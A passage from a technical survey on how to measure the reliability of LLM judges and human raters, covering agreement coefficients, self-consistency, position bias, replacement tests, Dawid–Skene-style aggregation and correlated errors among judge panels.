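In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the largest comparison of raw and chance-corrected agreement for LLM judges. They ran 21 models from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 verdicts on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons in which experts chose the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie. JudgeBench has 350 items where one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

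On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, but it was only 0.51, compared with raw agreement of 84.9%. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Norman and colleagues attribute the drop from raw agreement to kappa on MT-Bench to chance agreement of about one third, since there are three possible verdicts. But that chance rate would only lower 84.9% to a kappa of 0.77, so it can't explain the whole drop. Most of the rest probably comes from comparisons that people called a tie, which the raw figure leaves out and kappa appears to include. The judges do agree with people less than 85% suggests, but much of the difference seems to come from cases where people had no preference.

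Rankings also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where its kappa was 0.28. A judge that predicts people's preferences fairly well may still be poor at recognising a correct answer, so an organisation that needs a judge to find factual errors should test it on that task.

### More than two raters, and scores instead of verdicts

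Cohen's kappa works for two raters who sort outputs into categories. Other designs need other coefficients:

- **Fleiss' kappa** is for panels of three or more raters, with the same number of verdicts on each output. It averages the share of rater pairs that agree and estimates chance agreement from how often the whole panel used each category. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, report it alongside raw agreement. On yes/no questions about climate articles, 79% agreement gave 0.57. On a task with 16 categories, 33% agreement still gave 0.26, because chance agreement there was only about 9%.
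- **Krippendorff's alpha** also works when some verdicts are missing or each output has a different number of raters, which is common in large operations. It is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. The user chooses how much each disagreement counts. On a five-point scale with squared differences, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1, and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16.
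- **The intraclass correlation** is for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs. If those account for 60% of the variation, differences in raters' severity for 10% and everything else for 30%, it is 0.60. An ordinary correlation would miss the severity, since a rater who always scores one point lower than a colleague correlates perfectly with them.

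Reports of the intraclass correlation should state whether it describes one rater or a panel's average. In the example above, averaging five raters divides the 40% of unwanted variation by five, so the correlation rises to 0.60 / 0.68 = 0.88, although no rater has become more reliable. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a value of 0.996 for the average of nine people's ratings. The average correlation between pairs of those people was 0.967, which is still unusually high.

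### How often raters repeat their own verdicts

Two raters may disagree because each is inconsistent. Organisations can check for this by showing a rater the same output twice, preferably with a delay in between and the earlier verdict hidden.

How consistently people repeat their own judgments depends heavily on the task. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between the same pairs of AI answers three days apart and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), the author labelled the grammar of formulaic medieval Latin and repeated over 99% of the labels weeks or months later. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people's ratings correlated at 0.79 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.67 with other people's, so some of the apparent disagreement between people was inconsistency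 within each person.

Self-agreement also limits how often any judge can match people's choices. If people have fixed preferences but choose according to them only 80% of the time, their choices in two sessions would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, as in the first of these studies. Even a judge that always picked the option each person preferred would match only 80% of the choices from one session.

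LLM judges are usually more consistent than people on this kind of task, but they are not perfectly consistent. At temperature 0, a setting that removes most random variation from a model's output, Norman and colleagues found an average alpha of 0.94 between repeated runs on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times at temperature 0 on 50 comparisons of two models' answers. Its verdict was the same every time on 40 comparisons, but on the other ten, two runs disagreed about a third of the time. The overall winner was still the same in every run, so the instability matters more for decisions about single outputs than for averages.

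Consistency can be much worse with random variation left on. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on MT-Bench and found alphas between 0.27 and 0.56. Even the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

Turning the randomness off doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. On a test of factual errors in summaries, one of Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 69.8% in a single random run and 69.3% with randomness off. The majority verdict of three random runs reached 72.3%. A stable result may require more than three runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability.

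A judge can also be consistently biased. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement of the judges tested, at 0.992, but the first answer's win rate was 19 percentage points from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a self-agreement of 0.988 and was 12.5 points from 50%. Reversing the order changed Qwen's verdict on 37% of JudgeBench items. Repeated trials need to vary the order, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be useless but still have perfect self-agreement.

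Newer models still have this problem on some questions. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared research ideas. On novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict in both orders at least 89% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so at least 80% of the time. On significance and clarity, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict only 72% to 76% of the time.

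### One judge and two human panels

A judge's agreement with human raters also depends on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries produced by 16 systems from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had one judge, the open model Qwen2.5-32B, rate the same summaries and compared its scores with the experts' average and with the crowdworkers' average.

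| Comparison | Correlation across the four qualities |
|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Judge and crowdworkers | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.61 to 0.63 |

The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so they weren't rating at random, but their ratings hardly depended on which system had written the summary. The system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' average ratings and about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the source article instead, for reasons that Narayanan could not identify. An organisation could not rely on this panel to choose the best system, despite the raters' agreement.

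A stronger judge wouldn't have solved the problem. As Narayanan increased the judge model's size from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers stayed close to zero.

This doesn't prove that the experts were right. They rated the summaries twice and could see one another's first scores the second time. In the first round their alpha was 0.41, lower than the 0.49 of the crowdworkers, who rated once and anonymously. In the second round it rose to 0.71. SummEval is also only one dataset, and Narayanan found very few others that would allow the same comparison. Still, a figure for "agreement with humans" means little without a description of the humans and how they worked.

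### Comparing a judge with a person

Agreement between people is a better benchmark for an automated judge than a verbal label such as "substantial agreement". In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge decided whether chatbot replies broke particular rules, and six people labelled the same replies. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and individual people and 0.76 between pairs of people, so the judge agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

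The comparison is less fair when researchers measure the judge against a panel's median but measure people against one another, because a median smooths out individual quirks and is easier to match. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) gave people the same advantage by comparing each rater with the median of the others.

The test used commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes. Six people had rated how well each message explained the reason for a change. On the half of the messages where the raters disagreed most, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the median and a held-out person had 0.57, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 looked better than a human rater when its 0.63 was compared with the alpha among the people, which was 0.40.

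On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo's lead was larger, at 0.43, and remained after this correction. He and colleagues then put a person in the judge's place and let the other raters determine which summaries counted as disputed. That person had a similar lead, of 0.39 to 0.48. The lead arises because raters selected for disagreeing with each other look worse than anyone who wasn't part of the selection. Over all outputs, the best judges from the original studies scored below the held-out person on all three benchmarks that He and colleagues examined. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those older judges.

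### Deciding whether a model can replace a person

The Alternative Annotator Test, which Calderon and colleagues developed, turns the comparison with a held-out person into a yes-or-no decision:

1. Have at least three people judge the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen outputs, and have the model judge them too.
2. Set one person aside. For each output, work out what share of the other people the model agrees with, and what share the person agrees with.
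3. Find the percentage of outputs on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the percentage on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance from the person's percentage, because people cost more than models. Calderon and colleagues use 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled raters and 10 for crowdworkers. The model beats the person if its own percentage is significantly higher than the result.
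5. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests.
6. Accept the model if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the model agrees with more of the other raters than the person does on 10 of 100 outputs, the person agrees with more of them on 14, and the two tie on 76. Ties count for both, so the model scores 86% and the person scores 90%. If the person is an expert, the test gives the model an allowance of 20 points, so it has to beat 70%, which it does easily. If the person is a crowdworker, the allowance is 10 points, so the model has to beat 80%, and a lead of six points over 100 outputs could easily be luck. A model can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. The allowance is largest for experts because they cost the most, which makes the test most lenient where the human raters know the most. An organisation checking medical advice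 might reasonably set the allowance to zero.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With no examples in the prompt, none passed on chatbot comparisons or news summaries, but nearly all passed on restaurant reviews. Results also varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour, but the models struggled with questions about asymmetry and irregular borders. Testing a model on each question separately would be safer than approving it for skin lesions as a whole.

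The procedure requires the same people to label all the outputs, which large operations can rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human verdicts for each output, replaces one with the model's and measures how alpha changes, repeating this with hundreds of random samples. The model passes if the test can rule out a fall in alpha of more than 10% of the human disagreement. If the human raters' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the limit is a fall of 0.04.

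Omar and colleagues applied this test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with the default prompt, and in 95 (47%) with each model's best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. High human agreement didn't guarantee a pass. On a dataset about loneliness, people had an alpha of 0.90, but the highest alpha after replacing one of them with a model was 0.61.

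Passing the test means little when human raters barely agree, because the model can hardly lower their agreement further. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when the human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and at least five of their own datasets are below that threshold.

### When raters agree and are wrong

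One of Omar and colleagues' datasets is a set of images with known answers. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Agreement was a good guide to correctness on these images, but the average person was right 94% of the time.

Agreement is a poor guide to correctness when human raters share a mistake. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical verdicts, the best possible model in their test always gives the majority's verdict. It would get a perfect score even on outputs where the majority is wrong.

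Shared mistakes also raise agreement. If two reviewers each miss 20% of defects independently, they agree on 68% of defective outputs, because they both catch 64% and both miss 4%. If they miss exactly the same defects, they agree on 100%, but each still misses 20%, and the second reviewer catches no defects that the first misses.

LLM judges appear to share some weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested whether irrelevant pressures, such as an appeal to authority, changed judges' verdicts. When one 2026 judge changed its verdict on a prompt, a second judge also did so 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge did not. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, the two LLM judges also gave identical verdicts more often than two people did. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement between two people with separate training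 and experience.

People can also agree for different reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked people to explain their decisions about whether one sentence follows from another. In about 13% of cases, people who gave the same label had understood the text differently. The new panel was divided on 12 items where an earlier, smaller panel had been unanimous.

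### What disagreement can mean

Low agreement can result from vague instructions as well as careless raters. When people in the same study disagreed, they had often judged different parts of the sentence. Clearer instructions could fix that.

Raters may also understand the question the same way but apply different thresholds. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced raters agreed on 62% of items. In the next round, a new rater joined two of them, and agreement fell to 39%. The new rater found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. This is a difference in severity, which an organisation can measure and adjust for.

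Some disagreements, such as whether a joke about religion is acceptable, come from people's values, and a rubric can remove them only by choosing a side. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" for such cases because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be valid.

Repeated trials help separate these differences from noise. A rater who flags the same joke again a month later probably holds a stable view, while one who passes it the second time may have been unsure or distracted. If agreement rises after the organisation rewrites the rubric, the old wording probably caused some of the disagreement.

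The usual practice is to average the verdicts or take the majority. This works well against random errors. In Narayanan's data, the reliability of coherence ratings was 0.49 for one crowdworker and 0.83 for the average of five. But it also discards information. If six of ten raters pass the joke and four flag it, the majority label is "pass", just as if all ten had passed it. The organisation can no longer tell that the joke would offend a large minority, or that a judge trained on these labels has learned to ignore that minority.

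An organisation can easily store all the verdicts and still make a single decision. It can also vary its decision rule with the stakes, so it might release a joke that four out of ten raters flagged but hold back medical advice that only two flagged. When it evaluates a judge, it can give disputed outputs less weight without dropping them. The summary score from He et al. does this. In ratings of how well commit messages explain the reason for a change, the most disputed half of the messages receives only 17% of the weight.

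A model that replaces human raters can also erase minority views unnoticed. In Omar and colleagues' simulations with two groups of raters, a model that followed the larger group usually passed their test, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the panel. They suggest a stricter version that also fails a model if it makes the panel much more consistent than people are. An organisation that knows each rater's group can instead run the test separately for each group, but this requires at least three verdicts from every group on each output.

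## Estimating a rater's accuracy with and without known answers

Agreement alone can't show which of two disagreeing raters is right. An organisation can measure accuracy by mixing known-answer items, which are outputs whose correct verdict it already knows, unmarked into a rater's ordinary work. If it has too few of these, a statistical model can estimate the correct verdicts and the raters' error rates together. The model works well unless the raters make the same mistakes, in which case its estimates are poor.

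### Known-answer items

An organisation has to decide how to choose the items, how often to show them and what score a rater needs, as *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) notes. A short test makes it hard to set the pass mark. A reviewer who gets 18 out of 20 right has an estimated accuracy of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 97%. If the organisation accepts only reviewers who get at least 18 right, luck decides many cases:

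| True accuracy | Chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 4% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 95% | 92% |

The rule rejects about a third of the reviewers who are right 90% of the time and accepts a fifth of those who are right 80% of the time. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 percentage points would take about 140 items.

Sensitivity takes even more work to measure. At a defect rate of 5%, 20 items drawn from ordinary work would include one defective output on average. If the organisation uses ten defective and ten acceptable items instead, a reviewer who catches nine of the ten defects could still have a true sensitivity from 60% to 98%.

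*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of known-answer items should equal the square root of the number of labels a rater provides. A reviewer who gives 400 verdicts would get 20 such items. Hippocratic AI's clinicians, who gave about 49 verdicts each, would get only seven.

Small sets of items also become less reliable with reuse, because raters notice the repeats and may warn one another. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) lists such collusion among the method's known weaknesses. A reviewer who recognises half of the items and always gets those right, but is right on only 70% of other outputs, will score 85%. One remedy is to make new items from old ones, for example by changing the dose in a reply that reviewers have already approved. But planted errors may be easier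 or harder to spot than the ones an AI system makes.

A known-answer item also needs an answer that nobody disputes, and outputs with undisputed answers tend to be easy to judge. Suppose a reviewer is right on 95% of easy outputs and 70% of hard ones, and half of the real work is hard. The reviewer's accuracy on the real work is 82.5%, but a test of only easy items would estimate it at 95%. The 2025 paper selects the questions with the most certain answers, which protects raters from a faulty answer key but makes this overestimate worse.

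Using an expert's verdicts as the answer key avoids the bias towards easy items, but experts make mistakes too. Walter and Irwig, writing about medical tests, warn that treating a senior clinician as error-free biases the error rates estimated for everyone else. If the senior is right 90% of the time and a junior 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 86% of cases. The junior will appear 86% accurate despite being more accurate than the senior. A junior who had copied the senior's habits would appear nearly perfect.

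### The Dawid–Skene model

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate error rates without treating anyone as error-free. They were writing about patient records, where observers can make errors and the true answer may be unavailable. Their model assumes that each output has a hidden true class, such as defective or acceptable. Each rater has a table with the probability of each verdict for each true class. With two classes, the table contains the rater's sensitivity and specificity, along with their complements.

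If the true classes were known, the tables would be easy to work out, and if the tables were known, so would the probable classes. The method therefore alternates between the two. The documentation of Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, a software implementation, describes an "E-step" that estimates the classes from the tables and an "M-step" that estimates the tables from the classes. A common starting point is the share of raters who gave each verdict. The following example shows one round with three raters and ten outputs:

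| Outputs | A | B | C | Share of flags | Probability of a defect after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Flag | Flag | Flag | 100% | 99% |
| 4–5 | Flag | Flag | Pass | 67% | 90% |
| 6 | Pass | Pass | Flag | 33% | 7% |
| 7 | Flag | Pass | Pass | 33% | 17% |
| 8–10 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0% | 1% |

1. Treat the share of flags as the probability that an output is defective. These probabilities add up to 5, so the model starts with five defective and five acceptable outputs.
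2. Estimate each rater's table, counting output 4, for example, as two thirds of a defective output and one third of an acceptable one. Rater A flagged outputs 1 to 5 and 7, whose probabilities add up to 4⅔, so A's sensitivity is 4⅔ out of 5, or 14/15.
3. Use the tables to estimate the classes again. If output 7 is defective, the chance of its three verdicts is 14/15 × 2/15 × 5/15 = 0.041. If it is acceptable, the chance is 4/15 × 13/15 × 13/15 = 0.200. The two classes are equally common, so the probability of a defect is 0.041 / (0.041 + 0.200) = 17%.
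4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The tables from the first round are:

| Rater | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14/15 (93%) | 11/15 (73%) |
| B | 13/15 (87%) | 13/15 (87%) |
| C | 10/15 (67%) | 13/15 (87%) |

Outputs 6 and 7 each received one flag, but output 6 is now less likely to be defective because A, who rarely misses a defect, passed it. In the second round, A's estimated sensitivity rises to 98% and C's falls to 61%. If the procedure runs to the end, it rates B as perfect only because B always voted with the majority. Ten outputs are far too few for real use, but the example shows that the model estimates each rater's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among raters.

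The verdicts alone can't show which class is which, because the model would fit the data equally well if "defective" and "acceptable" swapped places and every rater's table changed to match. Starting from the share of flags settles this by assuming that most raters are right more often than not.

The model also needs at least three raters. Two raters' pass-or-flag verdicts form four patterns, which provide three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the defect rate). With three raters, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026) used Dawid–Skene to merge two LLMs' labels for more than 35,000 code comments. The study had more than two categories, but two raters are still too few. Where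 the LLMs disagreed, it was impossible to tell from the labels alone which was more reliable.

### The weight of a verdict

Once the error rates are known, each verdict has a natural weight. The odds of a defect start at the ratio of defective to acceptable outputs. Each verdict then multiplies the odds by how much more likely that verdict is for a defective output than for an acceptable one. If a rater has the same accuracy p on both classes, a flag multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p) and a pass divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

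log odds of a defect = log(defective share / acceptable share) + Σ ± log(p / (1 − p))

The sign is plus for a flag and minus for a pass. A rater who guesses has a weight of 0. The weight is 0.85 at an accuracy of 70%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%.

Suppose a 90% rater flags an output, two 70% raters pass it, and the two classes are equally common. The log-odds sum is 2.20 − 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.50, which gives odds of 1.65 to 1, or a 62% probability, that the output is defective, even though most of the raters passed it. If the organisation instead weighted each vote by the rater's accuracy, in a weighted vote like Beskorovainyi's, the two weaker raters would win by 1.4 to 0.9.

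The result also depends on how common defects are. In a random sample where 5% of outputs are defective, the same three verdicts would imply only an 8% probability of a defect. Among outputs flagged by the automated check in the running example, 49% of which are defective, the probability would be 61%. An organisation that applies the weights without the first term of the formula will therefore block too many good outputs when defects are rare.

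Most raters have different error rates for the two classes, so a flag adds log(sensitivity / (1 − specificity)) and a pass subtracts log(specificity / (1 − sensitivity)). The reviewers in the running example have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so each flag adds 2.08 and each pass subtracts 1.50. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that the best rule reverses the verdicts of any rater whose sensitivity and specificity add up to less than one.

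These weights magnify errors in the estimated accuracy. The reviewer who got 18 out of 20 right could have a weight from about 0.8 to 3.5, and a reviewer who got all 20 right would have an infinite weight and overrule everyone else. A simple safeguard is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to each record. The first reviewer's estimated accuracy becomes 19/22, or 86%, and the weight falls to 1.85. If that reviewer were the one who flagged the output in the example, the probability of a defect would be 54% instead of 62%.

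### Difficult outputs and graded scores

Dawid–Skene gives each rater the same error rates on every output in a class. This is unfair to reviewers who handle escalated cases, because harder work makes them look less accurate. GLAD, a model from 2009, adds a measure of difficulty for each output. The chance that a rater is right becomes:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ab))

Here a is the rater's ability and b is how easy the output is. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when b is 1 and 62% of the time when b is 0.25. As b approaches zero, every rater's accuracy approaches 50%, the same as guessing. The weight log(p/(1 − p)) equals a × b, so verdicts on hard outputs count for less. But GLAD has to estimate difficulty from disagreement between raters, so an output that every rater gets wrong in the same way looks easy.

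When raters give scores instead of verdicts, Dawid–Skene has too much to estimate. On a five-point scale, it needs 20 probabilities for each rater because it ignores the order of the scores and treats a 4 and a 5 as simply different categories. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, replaces the hidden class with a continuous quality θ and describes each LLM judge with five numbers, a reliability α and four thresholds β:

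P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αθ − βₖ)))

If α is large, the judge's scores rise steeply with quality, and if it is close to zero, they hardly depend on quality. The thresholds describe how lenient the judge is. Like Dawid–Skene, AGORA needs no known answers and alternates between estimating the outputs and estimating the judges.

Ahn proves that when quality is continuous, Dawid–Skene's accuracy can level off below the best achievable accuracy, however many outputs it has, while AGORA's keeps approaching it. When quality comes in distinct levels and the scale has between three and ten categories, Dawid–Skene still needs more outputs than a version of AGORA adapted to that case. With two categories, as in pass-or-flag verdicts, neither has an advantage.

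Ahn tested the methods on 100 random panels of five LLM judges, using summaries (SummEval), chatbot dialogues (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22). The table shows the average correlation with human ratings:

| Method | SummEval, 50 outputs | SummEval, all | Topical-Chat, 50 outputs | Topical-Chat, all | WMT22, 50 outputs | WMT22, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
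| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| GLAD | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.718 | 0.712 | 0.445 | 0.437 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain average on all three benchmarks with only 50 outputs, and slightly better with the full sets. AGORA came first in every column, but never led the plain average by more than 0.027. An organisation with few outputs per rater would do almost as well by averaging the scores.

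### Testing whether errors are independent

All three models assume that raters' errors are independent given the true answer and, in GLAD, the item's difficulty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this assumption with nine LLM judges from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 items from the MNLI dataset, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each item also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common human label as correct.

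For each pair of judges, Kohli computed the correlation between their errors across the items, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The average was 0.391. This figure can be converted into an effective number of votes. If n judges' errors have the same variance v and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For independent judges it would be v divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives:

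effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about two independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, since a hundred would be equivalent to only 2.5 independent judges, and the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. They gave a unanimous verdict on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

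Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, and compared several ways of combining the verdicts:

| Result | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
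| Expected accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Dawid–Skene beat the majority vote on only one of the four datasets. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on known answers raised the result on MNLI by just 0.2 points. The best single judge did much better on three datasets, but an organisation would need known answers to identify it.

Some of the correlation arises because everyone finds certain items hard. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them, but shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% with finer groups. A more serious objection is that an ambiguous item may not have a single correct answer, so judges who share a reasonable minority reading would all count as wrong. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes.

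Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and a panel with the best judge from each company had only 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data, found that model family made a bigger difference, with an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The 21 combinations had about 2.6 effective votes. That panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be useful even with few effective votes.

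The effective number also depends on what the panel is for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same three language datasets and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes for right-or-wrong errors. They also measured how closely the panel's split of verdicts matched the split among 100 people. On that measure, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people and reached at least 94% of the limit projected for an unlimited number of similar judges.

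Replacing strong but redundant judges can help more than adding new ones. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two with judges ranked 15th or lower, which raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. But they chose and scored the panels on the same items, so some of this small gain may be luck.

Panels of people appear to be more independent. Kohli estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes from ten human labels per item, but drew the labels at random from all 100 people's answers. Real reviewers who share training, instructions or an AI assistant could be much less independent.

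### How a bloc hides a better rater

Correlated errors also distort the estimates of raters' accuracy. Suppose five raters judge outputs that are equally likely to be defective or acceptable. Three run on the same model and always give the same verdict, which is right 70% of the time. The other two work independently and are each right 90% of the time.

The three raters in the bloc always form a majority, so the majority's verdict is right only 70% of the time. Each member of the bloc always agrees with that verdict and so appears to be 100% accurate. Each independent rater agrees with the bloc when both are right (63% of outputs) or both are wrong (3%), and so appears to be 66% accurate. Dawid–Skene makes these estimates worse because it treats the bloc's perfect agreement as three separate pieces of evidence. It estimates that the bloc is always right and gives its verdicts more weight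 in every round. A reputation score based on these estimates would then reduce the influence of the two best raters.

If the organisation knew that the bloc was effectively one vote, it could do much better by following the two independent raters whenever they agreed and using the bloc only to break ties. The independent raters are both right on 81% of outputs and disagree on 18%, and the bloc gets 70% of those disagreements right. The combined accuracy is therefore 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.70 = 93.6%.

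Real blocs are rarely this uniform, but a calculation that assumes independence can still go wrong. Balasubramanian and colleagues constructed an example with three judges, two of which usually vote alike. For one set of votes, the independence formula gives one answer a 97% probability, but the true probability is 4%. The formula uses each judge's correct error rates, so the mistake comes entirely from treating their votes as independent.

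### Repairing the estimates

Known-answer items can expose the bloc, because its members will get only about 70% of them right. But mixing a few into the data for Dawid–Skene won't be enough. If 20 out of 2,000 outputs have known answers and the model gives every output equal weight, the bloc will still appear to be right on the 1,980 unknown outputs and about 14 of the known ones, an accuracy of 99.7%. The organisation should instead estimate error rates from the known answers alone and use those rates to weight the verdicts on the other outputs.

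Correct error rates solve the problem for a bloc of three, whose combined weight is 2.54 (about 0.85 each). The two independent raters have a combined weight of 4.39, so they win whenever they agree. But a bloc of six would have a weight of 5.08 and win every time, although it has no more information than a bloc of three. The organisation also needs to check which raters miss the same known-answer items and count those raters together as little more than one vote.

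Independent human ratings can serve the same purpose even if the people make mistakes. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time and has no errors in common with the five raters would agree with each bloc member on 66% of outputs and with each independent rater on 82%. The reviewer's own errors lower both figures but leave the raters in the right order. If the reviewer's accuracy q is known, the correction used earlier for the check's defect rate also gives a rater's true accuracy:

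p = (agreement + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

This correctly gives 70% for the bloc members and 90% for the others. It works only if the reviewer cannot see the other verdicts and does not rely on the same AI system to decide.

Another approach is to model the dependence between judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues use Ising models, which include a term for how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together. They tested these models with six LLM judges and between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled outputs per task. Compared with a weighted majority vote, accuracy rose from 82% to 90% on whether a passage answered a question, from 72% to 79% on toxic comments, and from 61% to 68% on errors in summaries. *CARE* (2026) models hidden influences that several judges share, such as a preference for long answers, and reports more accurate combined scores than simpler methods. In Ahn's comparison, however,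 it did slightly worse than Dawid–Skene on all three full benchmarks.

None of these methods can correct an error that every rater shares from verdicts alone. More elaborate models also need more data. According to *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), adding judges uses up some of the limited labelled data for fitting and checking the weights, and simple methods often capture most of the useful information on current benchmarks. An organisation with a few hundred known answers would probably do better to use them to find accurate raters that make different errors than to fit a complicated model to a large panel.

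Escalating only split verdicts would have missed all 29 unanimous errors in Kohli's main test. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, look for such errors by changing the order of the answers or the rubric and checking whether the panel's preferences shift. They combine these shifts with other warning signs into a risk score that needs no known answers. On a benchmark of exam questions, the panel's majority was wrong on 23% of all items but on only 6% of the half with the lowest risk scores. Across their five benchmarks, the error rate in the lowest-risk half ranged from 6% to 24%.

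## Rater severity and how it drifts

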